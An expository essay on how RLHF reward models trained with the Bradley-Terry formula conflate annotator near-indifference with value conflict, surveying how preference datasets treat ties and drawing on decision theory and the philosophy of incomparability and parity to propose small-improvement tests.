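# Telling indifference apart from value conflict in human judgment data

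## How human comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly for qualities that no program can easily check. A test can show whether code runs, but it is harder to check whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, mentions creativity, pace and plot as things people care about and software cannot readily verify. For such outputs, developers ask people which of two they prefer, then train the system to produce more of what people chose.

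People comparing two outputs do not always have a clear preference. One person may hesitate or choose differently on different days, and a group may split evenly. This can happen because the outputs differ little on anything the person cares about, which is called near-indifference. It can also happen because different values give the person strong reasons to choose each output, which is called value conflict. The two states call for different treatment, but they can produce identical comparison data, and the usual way of training a reward model on that data does not tell them apart.

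### From choices to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a person (the annotator) sees two options, usually two replies to the same prompt, and is asked which is better. Developers could instead ask for a grade on each reply. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early and influential demonstration of the method, found that people give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons are just as useful for learning.

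In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this format assumes a single best answer and gives annotators no way to say they cannot choose. Repeating a forced choice many times with one person, or giving it to many people, yields a choice share, which is the fraction of times annotators pick a given option.

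A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both replies changes nothing. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. As Christiano and colleagues point out, chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the ratings have no other meaning.

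Fitting the model means adjusting the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people actually made. Let s be the choice share of A for some pair, and P the probability that the formula assigns to A. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −[s log P + (1 − s) log(1 − P)]

and it is smallest when P equals s. Solving for the scores gives r(A) − r(B) = log(s/(1 − s)). If three quarters of the choices go to A, the fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If half of them do, the gap is zero. (This holds exactly only when the network can fit each pair freely. In practice one network scores all the replies, including many that nobody has compared, so what it learned from other pairs also shifts the result.)

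Training then puts the scores to work. The AI system writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting system, since unlimited pursuit of the score tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. With the usual form of this penalty, the ideal end point has a simple description. Write p for the probability of a reply after training, q for its probability before, and β for the strength of the penalty:

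p(A)/p(B) = [q(A)/q(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

So when two replies have equal scores, training doesn't change their relative frequency. If the starting system gave one reply more often than the other, the trained system does too.

### Two pairs with the same choice share

Suppose a user asks how long to hard-boil an egg, and two replies both say about ten minutes in nearly the same words. The first is slightly more candid about the time depending on the egg, and the second is slightly friendlier. If we score each reply on honesty and kindness, in that order, and subtract the second reply's scores from the first's, we get (0.1, −0.1). We call this the paraphrase pair.

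Now suppose a dying patient asks how much time is left. One reply bluntly gives the honest estimate, a few weeks. The other leaves out the estimate and describes comfort and the days the patient can still spend with family. In this prognosis pair, the blunt reply minus the comforting one is (3, −3).

Suppose an annotator gives honesty and kindness equal weight and adds up the differences between two responses on each, with the choice noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The sum is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for the paraphrase pair and 3 − 3 = 0 for the prognosis pair. In both cases, the formula gives a choice share of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The fitted scores are therefore equal within each pair, and they don't show whether the differences that cancelled were small or large.

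This matters even when the annotator's own weights make the two replies come out level, because those weights are never exactly right for everyone who will receive the reply. Consider a patient who wants the truth, and for whom honesty counts 1.5 and kindness 0.5. The first reply in the paraphrase pair is now better by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, while the blunt reply in the prognosis pair is better by 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, so a wrong pick there does thirty times as much harm. Training doesn't correct the wrong pick, because the two replies have equal scores. If the starting system chose the comforting reply over the blunt one nine times out of ten for such patients, the ideal trained system does so too. Training also preserves the starting system's preference between the boiled-egg replies, but nobody would notice the difference there.

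Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, make the same distinction with starker cases. They model a person who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities at once. Her priorities conflict strongly over whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand people, but none of them favors either option when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley-Terry model and its close relatives correspond to a special case of their framework, which reduces all the evidence to one score difference and treats any indecision as noise between two decisive answers. This result concerns what the model can represent. How often annotators of AI outputs face choices like the one about the mother is a separate empirical question.

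### Other causes of an even split

A choice share of 50% has further possible causes, and some of them have nothing to do with how the annotator values the options.

- **Inattention.** An annotator who clicks without reading will pick each option about half the time, whatever the options are.
- **Missing information.** The annotator knows what would make one reply better, but lacks a fact needed to tell which reply that is, such as the correct dose of an unfamiliar drug.
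- **An ambiguous question.** "Which is better?" can mean better for a child or better for a specialist, and an annotator who switches between the readings will switch answers.
- **Firm disagreement between groups.** Half of the annotators always choose the blunt reply and half always choose the comforting one, though none of them hesitates.

Developers most often guard against inattention. Christiano and colleagues assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random, so the predicted share of choices for the higher-scored option cannot exceed 95%, however large the score gap. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people judge replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, and removed 151 of the 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

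Groups also disagree in practice. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) estimated how often two groups of voters on a large public comparison site would favour opposite models from the same pair, and found substantial differences. A pooled share near 50% can completely hide this disagreement. Repeated answers from the same person would reveal it, because in a firmly divided population each person chooses the same option nearly 0% or nearly 100% of the time.

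From here on, "value conflict" means a conflict within one person, such as someone who sees both the case for telling the patient and the case for sparing her. Asking more people does not resolve that conflict. Disagreement between people raises separate questions about whose judgment should count and how to combine judgments, and those questions remain even if every individual is fully decided.

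### What annotators can answer

The simplest remedy would be to let annotators say more than "A" or "B", as Christiano and colleagues did. Their annotators watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and could prefer one, mark the two as equally good, or report that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded an "equal" answer as an even label, half for each clip, which trains the reward model to score the clips similarly, and left "incomparable" answers out of the data.

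The instructions to annotators suggest that the second rule was meant to discard comparisons that were hard to judge, not value conflicts. Annotators were to press "can't tell" when they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In the pendulum-balancing task, they were told to expect many such answers for clips where the pendulum had swung off the screen and the information they needed was missing. The instructions also settled many possible conflicts in advance. For example, a hopping robot should first of all move to the right, and height was only a tiebreaker. Discarding the label made sense there, but applying the same rule to questions about dying patients would delete the cases where an annotator sees strong reasons on both sides. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that practical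 systems still drop incomparable samples without checking whether the cause is a defective question or annotator or a real clash of objectives.

Current datasets offer a wider range of answers. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and compare replies from two unnamed models. They can choose either reply, declare a tie or judge both bad, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Voting is voluntary, so a visitor who cannot decide may leave without voting, and the votes will not show why. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes one public release of 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

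Arena visitors chose "tie" or "both bad" in about 30% of the 7,738 records sampled in *DIAL* (2026), with 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad" votes. *DIAL* excluded both from its analysis because its formulas require a winner. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also removed every tie from its 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, as one of several quality filters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* keeps ties and counts each as half a win for each side, which is the same arithmetic as the even label of 2017.

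There is some reason to think these ties mostly reflect near-indifference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Arena models, rising to 21.1% for pairs whose members win about equally often. But two models could win equally often because their replies differ little or because large differences cancel out. A visitor torn between two very different replies also has no better button than "tie".

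Other datasets record how strongly the annotator prefers the winner. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, and notes that developers who collected the finer answers still reduced them to a binary signal for training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Of its 821 usable judgments, 148 were ties. The reward model used only the 291 pairs with a "much better" answer, because slighter preferences had been less consistent when judgments were repeated. MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), records whether a preference is clear or slight. About 26% of its annotations are ties, which *ResponseRank* ignores in both training and evaluation.

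HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000 samples and no tie option. Annotators choose among six levels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or answer that neither response is valid. Three to five people judge each sample. Wang and colleagues keep the three answers that agree most, discard the sample if those differ by more than two points, and round the average. When annotators disagree mildly, as with −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to 0. The researchers release such samples but leave them out of reward model training.

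Strong disagreement is handled differently, and the outcome depends on the number of annotators. If three annotators answer −3, −3 and 3, the sample is dropped. If five answer −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3, the rule keeps the three matching answers and records a unanimous strong preference. Neither outcome shows that anyone disagreed, let alone that a single annotator was torn. Someone who sees an overwhelming case for both replies to the dying patient has to enter one number, and −1 would be a natural choice, as it would for someone who barely sees a difference between two replies about eggs.

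Some interfaces let annotators explicitly decline to choose, but the option usually covers other cases too. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "Both bad / cannot judge", which covered wrong responses, malformed responses and items that nobody could judge reliably. That may be enough for a task where correctness came first. For the prognosis pair, though, it would record an annotator's moral difficulty in the same category as broken formatting.

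## What indifference, value conflict and incomparability are

An annotator who has read two replies carefully and still has no favourite may find them equally good, or she may find neither one better without considering them equal. Most of decision theory rules out the second possibility by axiom.

### The completeness axiom

Economists usually describe a person's preferences with one relation, "at least as good as". The completeness axiom holds that for any two options A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. Anyone who represents preferences with a single number per option assumes completeness, because one of two numbers is always at least as large as the other. A reward model gives each reply one number, so its designers assume completeness before any annotator answers a question.

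In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann built a utility theory that parallels the standard one but does not assume that people can compare any two alternatives. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. Like others, it describes real people inaccurately, but he found it hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. Suppose a patient can have 20 more years of life at 70% of full health, or 15 more years at 90%. She may fully understand both options and still be unable to rank them, and it isn't obvious that this makes her irrational.

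Without completeness, a comparison has four possible outcomes:

- The person prefers A. She finds A at least as good as B, but not B at least as good as A.
- The person prefers B. The reverse holds.
- She is indifferent. She finds each at least as good as the other.
- The options are incomparable for her. She finds neither at least as good as the other.

(Near-indifference is looser than indifference in this exact sense, since it allows a slight preference.)

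Economists commonly held that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete, because a person ends up taking something whatever she thinks. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that choices reveal preferences in a straightforward way only if completeness holds. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, relaxed a standard consistency rule, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, and showed that an observer may still be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what someone chooses. Under that rule, if a person ever chooses A when B is available, then whenever both are available and B is an acceptable choice for her, A must be too.

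This can work because other options carry information about the pair. If A and B are equally good and the person prefers C to A, she must also prefer C to B. If A and B are incomparable, she can prefer C to A without ranking C against B. Seeing how A and B each compare with other options can therefore sometimes let an observer tell the two states apart, which is impossible from comparisons between A and B alone.

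### A set of utility functions

One utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, but a set of them can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved this for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms. For any such person there is a set U of utility functions with the following property:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

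For lotteries, u(A) is the expected utility of A. The person prefers A to B when at least one function in the set ranks A higher and none ranks B higher. She is indifferent when every function ranks A and B equally. The options are incomparable when one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, so the representation describes something about the preferences.

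One natural reading is that each function represents a weighting the person considers reasonable. Suppose an annotator thinks honesty could deserve any weight w between 0.8 and 1.2, with 2 − w left for kindness. In the paraphrase pair, the first reply's advantage is then 0.1w − 0.1(2 − w), which ranges from −0.04 to 0.04. In the prognosis pair, the blunt reply's advantage ranges from −1.2 to 1.2. Both ranges cross zero, so both pairs are incomparable for her. If she instead thinks the weights must be exactly equal, the two replies in each pair score the same and she is indifferent between them.

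This definition of incomparability depends only on which option each function ranks higher, and not on the size of the difference. It therefore gives two nearly identical replies about eggs the same label as two very different replies to a dying patient. Incomparability in this sense is a useful concept, but it does not distinguish near-indifference from value conflict. A theory that does so must also include the size of those differences.

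### Keeping the two sides apart

Flanigan and Si's framework does this. A person ranks whole decision rules separately by each of her priorities, where a decision rule specifies what an automated system should do on every input. To judge one comparison, she imagines changing the system's output on that input alone and asks how much better or worse the change is by each priority. The answer can depend on the system's outputs on other inputs. For example, someone who wants scarce goods to go to whoever has received least cannot judge one allocation without knowing the others. For honesty and kindness in a single reply, we can reasonably assume that the answer does not depend on other outputs, which simplifies the formulas.

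Write δⱼ for the gain on priority j from choosing A over B, on a scale where no gain or loss exceeds 1. Write ωⱼ for the priority's weight, with all the weights summing to 1. The evidence for each option is

s⁺ = Σ ωⱼ max(δⱼ, 0)  and  s⁻ = Σ ωⱼ max(−δⱼ, 0)

Priorities that favour A contribute only to s⁺, and priorities that favour B contribute only to s⁻. Flanigan and Si then define the valence r, which measures how much evidence there is in total, and the decisiveness κ, which measures how far it points one way:

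r = s⁺ + s⁻  and  κ = s⁺ − s⁻

Two thresholds turn these quantities into a latent state, a state of mind that an observer does not see directly. If r is below τᵣ, the person is in latent indifference. If r is at least τᵣ, she prefers A when κ ≥ τ_κ r, prefers B when −κ ≥ τ_κ r, and is in latent conflict when |κ| < τ_κ r. In latent conflict, there is plenty of evidence, but the surplus on one side is too small a share of it to produce a preference.

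If the largest possible difference on either value is 5 points, dividing by 5 gives (0.02, −0.02) for the paraphrase pair and (0.6, −0.6) for the prognosis pair. The thresholds are a free choice, and here they are τᵣ = 0.1 and τ_κ = 0.2.

| Comparison | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pair, equal weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| Prognosis pair, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | Conflict |
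| Prognosis pair, honesty weighted 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Prefers the blunt reply |

At equal weights the two pairs differ only in r, which the Bradley-Terry model ignores.

Flanigan and Si also model how people would answer, with some noise, if they could report their state. The chance of choosing A is h(β(κ − τ_κ r)), where h can be the Bradley-Terry curve and a larger β means less noise. The chance of choosing B is the same with −κ in place of κ, and the remaining probability goes to reporting conflict. With β = 10, an annotator who weighs the two values equally would report conflict between the replies to the dying patient 54% of the time and choose each reply 23% of the time, so her choices would still split evenly. For the egg replies she would always report indifference, because the model adds no noise to the indifference boundary.

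How a case is labelled depends heavily on the thresholds, and the framework doesn't specify where they lie for a given person. Someone with τᵣ = 0.01 would be in latent conflict over the eggs, since the evidence is balanced and just passes the threshold. That sounds wrong as a description of almost anyone's state of mind. The sizes of s⁺ and s⁻ are more informative than the label.

The annotator in the bottom row of the table prefers the blunt reply, so Flanigan and Si would not count her as conflicted. But her evidence for the comforting reply is 0.15, more than seven times the total evidence in the paraphrase pair. She has a value conflict in the ordinary sense, with strong reasons on both sides, but she has settled it, and latent conflict includes only unsettled cases.

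### Painful choices with answers, trivial choices without

Value conflict and incomparability can therefore each occur without the other. Value conflict depends on how strong the reasons on each side are, while incomparability depends on whether those reasons produce a ranking.

A person can confidently prefer one option and still hate losing what the other offered. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate but may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. The philosopher James Griffin warned that people mistake this feeling of irreplaceability for evidence that the options cannot be ranked. Likewise, if an annotator picks the blunt reply and feels bad about it, her regret shows that the other reply offered something that mattered, which is evidence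 of value conflict but not of incomparability.

Suppose a tourist is choosing between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. She would enjoy both, in different ways, and neither seems better. If the two trips were exactly equal, a hotel in Lisbon that was ten euros cheaper would decide it, but it may well not. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) makes the same point in *The Possibility of Parity* with a cup of pungent coffee and a cup of fragrant jasmine tea. You might judge, without agonising, that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would beat the original tea but not the coffee.

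Some philosophers have nonetheless treated incomparability as a kind of unresolved conflict. Chang attributes this view to Isaac Levi, and the person in Flanigan and Si's model has a single answer for "conflict or incomparability". Merging the two does little harm if the aim is only to find out whether someone can give a decisive answer. But it misdescribes the tourist in the Lisbon example, who has no ranking. She counts as indifferent if she cares so little about the weekend that she falls below τᵣ, and as conflicted if she cares more.

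| Choice | Strong reasons on both sides? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A sandwich or a plastic bag | No | Equal |
| Lisbon or Barcelona | No | None |
| Prognosis pair, honesty weighted 0.75 | Yes | Blunt reply preferred |
| Prognosis pair, no settled weighting | Yes | None |

All the definitions give the same result for the sandwich and the plastic bag in the trolley's path, where r is zero and every admissible utility function ranks the two equally.

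The definitions are less clear-cut when a trolley must hit either one's mother or a thousand strangers. Suppose that family and the number of lives saved each favour their side as strongly as possible. With equal weights, r is 1 and κ is 0, a clear latent conflict. If family gets 0.7 of the weight, κ is 0.4 in the mother's favour, and with τ_κ at 0.2 the person would save her, even though the two values still conflict. The example also shows a weakness in the paper's sample formula for saving as many people as possible. The formula gives a rule credit for sparing the larger group, whatever the margin, so two strangers would count against the mother exactly as much as a thousand do. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people can formalise the same priority in several ways, and a formula that counted lives would work better.

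A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Each option is supported by a different, strong value, so this is value conflict on any definition. The options may also be incomparable, depending on the details. He should probably stay if the crossing were nearly certain to fail, and go if it were easy and his help important. Philosophers disagree about whether the options are incomparable in the cases in between.

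In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the argument that her options may be equally bad, and that she faces a dilemma because two equally strong obligations of the same kind clash. In Flanigan and Si's framework, whether she is indifferent or conflicted depends on how one lists her priorities. If her only priority is to save as many of her children as she can, the options don't differ on it and she counts as indifferent. If each child is a separate priority, she is in extreme latent conflict. The second description is plainly closer to the truth, so value conflict is not always between values with different names.

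Most pairs of bad options are less dramatic. Two replies might insult the dying patient in slightly different words. An annotator could find both appalling and have no reason to choose either, because r adds up the differences between the options and doesn't measure how good they are. She is nearly indifferent between them, even though she cares a great deal about both. A comparison won't record her opinion of them unless the interface includes an option such as a "both bad" button.

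### What philosophers disagree about

Philosophers ask mainly whether one option is really better, while economists ask which one a person prefers. Philosophers also don't agree on terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, and reserves "incomparable" for options with no positive relation between them. Economists use "incomparable" for both.

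Most of the debate starts from an example by Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So none of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equally good) seems to hold between the two careers.

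Raz accepted the conclusion and held that some options cannot be ranked against each other. He also argued that refusing to rank certain things is part of valuing them properly. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation was that being capable of companionship requires believing that it cannot be compared with money. He rejected the idea that people are indignant because they believe companionship is worth more, since anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Another worry is that if options cannot be ranked, no choice between them can be justified. The usual reply is that a justified choice only requires that no available option be better, so choosing either career would be justified.

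Chang thinks Raz's example shows less than he supposed, because being better, worse or equal may not be the only ways for two things to compare. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. Suppose also that a line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, with each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A small change in one respect should not make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

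The argument's weak point is its claim about small changes. Chang restricts this claim to comparisons where one consideration can be balanced against another, because it fails elsewhere. Suppose two people's well-being cannot be traded off, and one outcome is better than another only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) cannot be ranked, but raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change has created a ranking. The same can happen in the multi-utility representation, which requires the same kind of unanimity among utility functions instead of people. Anyone who thinks that representation describes annotators correctly therefore has reason to doubt the chain from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.

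The chain also resembles the old paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. In *Heaps and Chains*, Luke Elson (2014) argues that parity seems possible because the comparisons are vague. Chang's answer is that people can settle vague cases arbitrarily. If Herbert is borderline bald and you have to sort him as bald or not bald, you can flip a coin, and you have no real disagreement with someone who sorts him differently. But a coin can't settle whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness, and two people who answer that question differently have something to argue about. Chang allows that there might be another kind of vagueness, whose borderline cases always remain open to argument, but thinks its defenders still have to explain it.

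John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks vagueness is enough to explain incomparability. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange, the purples at the far end are definitely not, and some colours in the middle are borderline. He treats Sartre's student in the same way. If the option of staying at home is held fixed while the student's chance of reaching Britain varies, there is a zone between the clear cases where it is indeterminate whether leaving is better.

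Broome once had a more ambitious argument that vagueness leaves no room for anything else. It relied on the principle that if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, in which a traveller prefers large countries to ones that are not large and otherwise doesn't care. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

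His remaining case rests mainly on a puzzle. On Monday the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one, though he could still have stayed. He has ended up with the dangerous crossing when he could have had the safe one. If staying definitely does not rank against either crossing, he did nothing wrong. But if it is vague how they rank, one of his choices was a mistake, because however one makes "better" precise, either the safe crossing was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous crossing. There may be no fact about which choice was the mistake.

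This is a neat result, but it depends on assuming that the student did something wrong. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that his mistake was to act on preferences that run in a circle. Broome replies that the student may have changed his mind overnight, which people are allowed to do. The same excuse seems to make Broome's own verdict less attractive. Allowing for vagueness also does not rule out incomparability, since Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* gives a formal model with room for both.

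On the epistemic view, either one option is better or the two are equal, but people cannot tell which. The view needs no relations beyond better, worse and equal, and ignorance is common. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from language that a ranking always exists. They hold that any two things one can assess as good, tall or expensive in the same sense can be ranked against each other, and that some obviously valid reasoning would fail without this rule. Risberg and Carlson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject one group of their arguments, those that start from the principle that anything good is better than anything not good. Broome's view can also be treated as a version of the epistemic view. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (2018) argues that if vagueness is ignorance of where sharp boundaries lie,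 then options in cases like Raz's are comparable and parity is impossible.

Chang's coffee and tea example is an objection to the epistemic view. If you have tasted both and judge that neither tastes better to you, it is odd to insist that you are missing some fact about your own taste. Chang extends the argument to a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the members have positive evidence for their conclusion, and that anyone who says they are wrong should explain why careful people keep making this mistake. The committee example is less persuasive than the drinks example. Annotators judging the prognosis pair are in a position more like the committee's, or worse, because they do not know what the patient wants to hear. The epistemic view is often the most plausible description of their case.

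### Which differences could show up in data

Near-indifference and value conflict differ in how much evidence supports each option. The person's choice share may not reveal that amount, but her other behaviour might, if it depends on r as well as κ. Indifference and incomparability differ in how the two options relate to third options, which is observable in principle. The simplest way to create a suitable third option is to improve one of the two slightly. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary randomly, and gives conditions under which that randomness can come from indifference or from indecisiveness.

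The four philosophical accounts are much harder to separate. Philosophers built all four to explain the same judgement, that a slightly better legal career still does not beat the musical one, so finding that judgement in annotators does not favour any of them. Broome's account implies that the case for leaving strengthens gradually as the crossing gets safer, but a smooth curve of choices would not favour it, because any account produces one once it allows for ordinary noise.

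Giving annotators more information is a better test, but it has limits. If they learn that the patient asked for a frank answer and then agree on the blunt reply, they were missing a fact. If they learn everything available and still hesitate, a defender of the epistemic view can still say that no one can know the answer, and no experiment will refute that.

Asking whether people would let a coin decide is a poor test of Chang's account against Broome's, because their answers would mostly reflect how much is at stake. The tourist may be happy to flip a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, while an annotator may refuse to let one decide what a dying patient hears. Chang does hold that arbitrary decisions settle vague cases and not hard ones, but her claim is that the coin could not make it true that Lisbon is better. The tourist can agree with that and flip it anyway.

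## Testing with small improvements, postponement and coin flips

If a tourist is undecided between Lisbon and Barcelona, and stays undecided when the hotel in one city becomes slightly cheaper, the two trips were not equal for her. Experimenters can test annotators the same way, by slightly improving one of two replies and checking whether the annotators now choose it. Experimenters can also charge for postponing the choice or letting a coin flip decide it, since someone who hardly cares which reply is chosen has no reason to pay for either.

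### The argument step by step

Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and its best-known case is Raz's lawyer and clarinettist. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to Sartre's student, who is choosing between joining the Free French (A) and staying with his mother (B).

1. The student prefers neither A nor B.
2. He prefers A+ to A, where A+ is joining with a slightly larger contribution to the fight.
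3. If A and B were equally good to him, he would prefer A+ to B.
4. He does not prefer A+ to B.
5. So A and B are not equally good to him.

The third step relies on transitivity, which implies that anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. Wang also stipulates that the student clearly understands the improvement, because an improvement he missed could not change his mind. The argument shows only that the options are not equal. It does not settle the dispute described above over whether they are incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked, but the test can still be useful.

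The fourth step depends on how large the improvement is. For the annotator who thought honesty could deserve any weight from 0.8 to 1.2, the replies in both running examples were incomparable. An improvement worth 0.1 puts the first egg reply's advantage between 0.06 and 0.14, so every weighting she considers reasonable now favours that reply. The same improvement puts the blunt reply's advantage between −1.1 and 1.3, so that pair remains incomparable. A small improvement therefore reveals how large the differences between replies are, which the definition of incomparability leaves out.

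### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not data. Suppose an annotator's weight on honesty, w, drifts from one occasion to the next, with every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely, and kindness gets 2 − w. The net advantage of the first reply in each pair is

paraphrase pair: 0.1w − 0.1(2 − w) = 0.2(w − 1), uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]

prognosis pair: 3w − 3(2 − w) = 6(w − 1), uniform on [−3, 3]

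Both pairs split evenly over many repetitions. Improving the first reply in each pair by 0.1 under any weights, such as by correcting a distracting typo, shifts the ranges to [0, 0.2] and [−2.9, 3.1]. The improved egg reply now wins every time, while the improved blunt reply wins 3.1/6 of the time, or about 52%.

More generally, if the net advantage is uniform on [−R, R], a bonus b raises the choice share to 1/2 + b/(2R), up to 100%. Ten repetitions would usually be enough to tell the two pairs apart, since the improved blunt reply would win all ten in only about one of 700 such runs. An experimenter could also increase the bonus until the share reaches 75%, which takes 0.05 for the egg replies and 1.5 for the replies to the dying patient. Finding the bonus needed is more informative than seeing a single bonus fail. Ten euros may not settle the tourist's choice, but a hundred probably would,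 which would show how little is at stake for her.

The two pairs respond differently in the example because the annotator's choices vary only with her weights. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, so a bonus of 0.1 raises both shares from 50% to 52.5%. If real annotators differ between the two pairs as in the example, that is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but if they don't, carelessness may be hiding a real difference.

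The test also misses some value conflicts. An annotator who is certain that honesty and kindness count exactly equally has R = 0 for both pairs, so the smallest bonus decides both, even though her reasons for each reply to the patient are as strong as before. The test detects a large difference combined with unsettled weights.

### When the improvement goes unnoticed

An annotator who overlooks the bonus will keep choosing as before. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) found that people easily miss real improvements even when only one attribute matters. They showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them according to the length of the line they picked. The longer line always measured 240 pixels, the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and each pixel was worth 33 cents. Participants knew that one line was always longer. When the difference was one pixel, they picked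 the longer line in 49.7% of forced choices. The share rose gradually, to 69% at five pixels and 96% at twenty.

The one-pixel result can look like incomparability, even though nobody has conflicting values about the length of a line. If A and B are both 239 pixels long and A+ is one pixel longer, A+ beats B only half the time. A+ also beats A only half the time, which shows that the improvement is too small to detect reliably. Any small-improvement test on annotators therefore needs to compare A+ with A as well as with B.

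Indifference is called thick when it covers a band of small differences. As Duffy and Smith recount, Luce (1956) imagined a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the one before. A drinker would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

Thick indifference breaks the third step of the argument, and checking A+ against A does not fully repair it. Suppose an annotator notices only differences larger than t. B is better than A by 0.5t, so she finds them equal. A+ is better than A by 1.2t, so she prefers it. But A+ is better than B by only 0.7t, so she finds those equal too. A bonus larger than 2t avoids this, since B can be at most t better than A without her noticing. Giving B the same bonus in a second round also helps, because B+ would be 1.7t better than A here and she would choose it.

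The band has no sharp boundary. In another set of trials, Duffy and Smith's participants could declare indifference and let the computer flip a coin. They did so in 19% of the trials with the one-pixel pair, but only one person did so on all five repetitions. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether an annotator can see a given improvement.

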